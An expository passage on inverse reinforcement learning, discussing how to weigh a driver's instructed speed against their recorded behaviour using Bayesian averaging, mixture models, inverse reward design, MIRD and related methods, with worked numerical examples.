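If a driver did not hold the instructed 20 m/s, a researcher can trust the instruction and treat every departure as an error, trust the behaviour and drop the instruction, or treat both as uncertain evidence about what the driver wants. The best choice depends on how the fitted cost function will be used.

### Three ways to use an instruction

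Trusting the instruction makes most sense when the aim is a machine that does the stated task. A company that wants a delivery vehicle to travel at 20 m/s has no reason to copy a demonstrator's preference for 23. It may still need the demonstrations to learn unstated details, such as how firmly to correct the speed. Fixing the target at 20 during the fit would distort that estimate. For the driver with C = 0.5 who cruises at 23, the fitted C would be 0.036, and a vehicle using it would take about 20 seconds to halve a speed error. It is better to estimate the driver's own target along with the weights, then replace 23 with 20. The vehicle then halves an error in about 2 seconds, as the driver does, but settles at 20 m/s.

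Dropping the instruction works for predicting the same driver under the same conditions, because the recording already reflects any effect the instruction had. An automated car making that prediction needs only the 23. The prediction may fail if someone gives the driver a different instruction.

Learning what people want is harder, because their behaviour can also be a poor guide. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Fifteen students drove a simulator course and were free to treat the speed limits as they usually would. In a later session, they rode in simulated automated cars with four driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs.

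On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, though the difference was significant in only two of the four driving tasks, and in one task they leaned towards a more aggressive style. Their preferred style correlated strongly (0.86) with the style they believed was theirs, but that belief had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they had driven. With 15 students, four styles and a simulator that did not move, the study cannot show which style they would ideally want. But it suggests that even a perfect estimate of someone's objective as a driver could be wrong for them as a passenger. A request to "drive like me" would also be unreliable, since many of the students misjudged how they drove.

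### Averaging the instruction and the behaviour

Suppose a researcher expects a driver who has been told to hold 20 m/s to have a preferred speed near 20, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The recording gives an estimate of 23 with a standard error of 0.5. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each number by one over its variance, which is 1 for the instruction and 4 for the behaviour:

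(1 × 20 + 4 × 23) / (1 + 4) = 22.4

For the example driver, a standard error of 0.5 takes about nine independent decisions, so the instruction has the same weight as 2.25 decisions by someone who prefers 20. With a hundred recorded decisions, the estimate would be 22.9 and the instruction would hardly affect it.

The result has a standard deviation of 0.45 m/s, which is smaller than the uncertainty in either source. This precision is misleading because the formula gives 0.45 m/s whether or not the sources agree. If the behavioural estimate were 30 m/s, the result would be 28 m/s with the same standard deviation. Even the 3 m/s gap in the example should occur less than 1% of the time if the researcher's assumptions are right, so it is more likely that the driver does not fit those assumptions.

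Averaging can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. If the driver at 23 m/s would prefer 26 m/s but has slowed down to compromise with the instruction, averaging lowers the estimate further below the driver's preference.

A mixture model allows for more than one kind of driver. Suppose half of drivers comply with the instruction and have preferred speeds centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other half ignore it and have preferred speeds centred on 22 with a standard deviation of 2. The table compares this mixture with the simple average, again using a standard error of 0.5 for the behavioural estimate.

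| Estimate from behaviour (m/s) | Simple average | Mixture | Probability that the driver complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 75% |
| 21.5 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 24% |
| 23 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 0.04% |
| 26 | 24.8 | 25.8 | Practically zero |

A compliant driver wants about 20, and the instruction gives no reason to lower the estimate for a driver who ignores it, so 22.4 fits neither kind of driver. The mixture uses the instruction when the driver's behavior is close to 20 and gives it little weight when the behavior is far from 20.

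The researcher can estimate the proportions and spreads from recordings of many drivers, but six students are too few. Some IRL methods already work in a similar way. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes multi-task IRL, which assumes that the demonstrations come from several experts doing different tasks and looks for reward functions that explain each expert's preferences.

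### Inverse reward design

The simple average treats the instruction as a noisy measurement of a preferred speed. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give a more detailed account of how a stated objective relates to the true one in *Inverse Reward Design*. They consider an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot while thinking of particular situations. The engineer is likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour in those situations, but it may be wrong elsewhere. In symbols,

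P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the design environment)

The number β sets how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula to give the probability of each possible true reward, given the stated one. If two candidates would have led the engineer to write the same reward, the stated reward cannot distinguish between them.

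Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The engineer's world contained dirt, grass and a target, and the test world also had lava on 5% of its squares. Because the engineer's world had no lava, the plausible true rewards included some that penalized it heavily. The robot planned for the worst of a sample of these rewards and, in the simple versions of the task, reliably avoided the lava. A robot that took the stated reward literally could drive through it. The task was much harder when the robot had to rely on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good.

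The same reading applies to an instruction to drive at 45 mph. An experimenter who was thinking of a clear, straight road might have written the same words whether or not she wanted drivers to slow down for bends, so her instruction is good evidence of the speed she wanted on straights but weak evidence of the speed she wanted in bends.

However, inverse reward design infers what the person who wrote the reward wants. At Purdue, the experimenters wrote the instructions and the students drove, so applying the method to those instructions would recover the experimenters' objective. That is useful for building a machine to do the experimenters' task. To learn about the students, a researcher also needs a model of how closely people follow instructions, such as the prior or the mixture in the speed example.

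One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations resembles the count of 2.25 decisions. It treats the stated reward as β imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour that the reward produces in the design environment, and runs ordinary IRL on them. β is set higher when the engineer is trusted more.

They did not test the method on rewards written by real people, and their simple model of the engineer's mistakes does not allow for systematic errors, such as always forgetting about comfort. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to a designer who writes a separate reward for each environment, and treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. An experimenter could similarly state one speed for straights and another for bends. But if the same oversight affected both statements, they would not be independent, and the method would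 be too confident.

Researchers still use the basic idea. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the reward given to an AI agent as an approximation of an unknown true reward that is too complex to write down exactly.

### When words and actions conflict

Krasheninnikov and colleagues study what to do when two sources imply different rewards. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned the toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. They aim to give a robot a set of plausible rewards to use until it learns more, without trying to decide which reward is true.

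Multiplying the two probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence, works badly here. Each candidate reward is very improbable under at least one source, so the result depends on the extreme tails of two distributions that are probably wrong. One of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' baselines assumes Gaussian errors in both sources, as does the calculation that gave 22.4.

Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behaviours instead of reward weights:

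1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, with a share b coming from an agent that pursues one reward and the rest from an agent that pursues the other.
3. Run IRL on the whole set to find a single reward that explains it.
4. Repeat with new values of b to build up a distribution of rewards.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that each reward in this distribution leads to behaviour whose average features lie between those of the two original rewards. If both original rewards make a robot use soap when washing dishes, so will every reward in the distribution. They also prove that, measured by the true reward, a robot that follows any reward in the distribution does no worse on average than one that follows the worse of the two originals.

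In the driving example, one reward would favour driving at 20 m/s and the other at 23 m/s. If the features are speed and its square, a set of trajectories with equal shares from both rewards leads to a reward for driving at about 21.5 m/s, so MIRD can produce compromises. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw b from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. With large sets of trajectories, about 40% of the resulting rewards would give an average speed within 0.3 m/s of either 20 or 23.

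They also propose a more cautious version, MIRD-IF, for cases where each source may be right about some features and wrong about others. It simulates agents with every combination of the two sources' weights. In a small cooking simulation, a robot can turn flour into dough, which is good for cake or toast, or use the flour directly for pasta. One source gives cake a large positive weight, the other gives toast a large positive weight, and both give pasta a small positive weight. A robot using MIRD should make dough and wait. MIRD-IF also considers the possibility that both large weights are wrong, in which case the person would want pasta, so a robot using it should leave the flour alone.

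Neither version assumes that anyone followed the instruction. Both are better suited to a robot that has to act before it can ask than to a researcher who wants to estimate a driver's preferred speed. By default, they give the two sources equal weight, which is too much for an instruction that the driver clearly ignored. The evidence for both versions comes from one toy environment, without human participants.

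### Using language to mark which features matter

An instruction can also help if a researcher uses it only to decide which features matter. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) do this in *Masked IRL*, where a robot arm carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A language model reads an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. The method learns from the demonstrations how those relevant numbers affect the reward. During training, it also adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward model if its output changes.

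In simulations, this approach outperformed an earlier method that used instructions without marking features by up to 15%, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot, covering 50 preferences. The gap between the trajectories chosen with the learned reward and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method. It was 59.4% smaller when the researchers supplied the correct marks themselves, so errors by the language model noticeably worsened the results.

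For a driver told to hold 20 m/s, the language model would mark speed as relevant, and a flexible enough reward model could then learn from the driving that the driver prefers 23 m/s. This is a much weaker use of the instruction than writing 20 into the reward formula, and it does not assume that the driver obeyed.

But the method assumes that the instruction mentions everything the driver cares about. Someone who slows down in bends for comfort is responding to the curve of the road. If the language model marks the curve as irrelevant, the method will reduce the reward model's reliance on it, and the reward model may attribute the slowing to other features. Hwang and colleagues did not test this, because the two experts who gave the real demonstrations guided the robot according to a preference they had been given.

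When the instruction is vague, the method makes the stronger assumption that the person was trying to demonstrate it. If someone says only "stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person meant to avoid. Its suggestions included the correct meaning 76.4% of the time. If the person swerved for some other reason, the language model may mistake that reason for the meaning of their words.

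### Targeted demonstrations and separate reliabilities

The method of Merker and colleagues, which asks people for new demonstrations of a feature they may have neglected, deals with inattention more directly. Merker and colleagues replace the single β of the Boltzmann model with one for each feature:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(sum over features of β_i × θ_i × feature_i)

θ_i is how much the person cares about feature i, and β_i is how reliably the demonstrations reflect it. Because demonstrations reveal only the product of the two, Merker and colleagues set the reliabilities from what they know about each set of demonstrations. For the original set, they give the neglected feature a low reliability and the others a high one. They reverse these values for the new set, which people provide after hearing which feature the robot is uncertain about.

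Merker and colleagues needed these settings to get the improvement of 0.021 in their mug experiment. When they treated every demonstration alike, the same demonstrations made the learned reward worse by 0.017. When they applied the separate reliabilities to all three groups, including the demonstrations given without guidance, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the assumption about attention rather than from any change in what people did.

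The assumption was reasonable in the experiment, because nearly everyone who heard the name of the feature reported concentrating on it. The method therefore assumes that people followed the later request, but not that they followed the original instructions on every feature. It also requires the right features. If a researcher keeps the target at 20 and decides that the driver at 23 was not paying attention to speed, dividing the fitted product of 0.036 by a reliability of 0.1 gives a C of 0.36. The driver, who had wrongly appeared indifferent to speed, now wrongly appears to care a lot about holding 20 m/s.

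### Lack of skill and a different goal

Models of demonstrator skill face the same difficulty. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) describe each demonstrator by their precision, or how consistently they choose good actions, and their accuracy, or how close their own reward is to the true one. They prove that ordinary IRL on pooled demonstrations performs only as well as the average demonstrator. In simulated grid worlds, their method did 30.3% better than ordinary IRL on average, and the advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but pursued the wrong reward.

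Their method defines the true reward as the part that the demonstrators share. Adding some amount to the shared reward and subtracting it from every individual deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data do not determine the split between them. The practical version of the method penalises large deviations. For a group of drivers who prefer speeds between 21 and 25, the shared target would probably end up near 23, even if the experimenter had asked for 20. The method can correct for one driver's unusual preference, but it cannot detect when the whole group departs from the requested speed in the same way.

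Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead attribute mistakes to false beliefs about how the world works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, they observe people on tasks with known goals and infer which beliefs would explain their actions. They then use those beliefs to infer the person's goals in new tasks or to help them. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, and their actions fitted a slower version of the game than the real one. When the computer translated each action into one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

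This method assumes that people followed the instructions in the tasks used to learn their beliefs. This is a safe assumption for players trying to land between two flags. But if a researcher used a drive at an instructed 20 m/s as one of these tasks, the driver who prefers 23 m/s would seem to have a false belief, for instance that the car loses speed much faster than it does. The assistance would then brake whenever the driver tried to hold 23 m/s.

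If a driver wants 20 but controls the car badly, the machine should keep that goal and improve the execution. If a driver wants 23 and holds it well, the researcher should change the goal in the model to 23 and leave the execution alone. A researcher who confuses the two cases will build a machine that either copies people's mistakes or keeps correcting things they did on purpose.

Seeing how a driver's speed changes with practice can help show which kind of driver it is, though behaviour alone cannot settle the question. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that if the average shortfall of people still learning a task shrinks towards zero, an observer can find out which action is best for them, but not how strongly they prefer it. A driver who starts at 23 and settles at 20 over several drives was probably still learning. If the speedometer is right, a driver who is still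 at 23 after plenty of practice probably wants to go at that speed.
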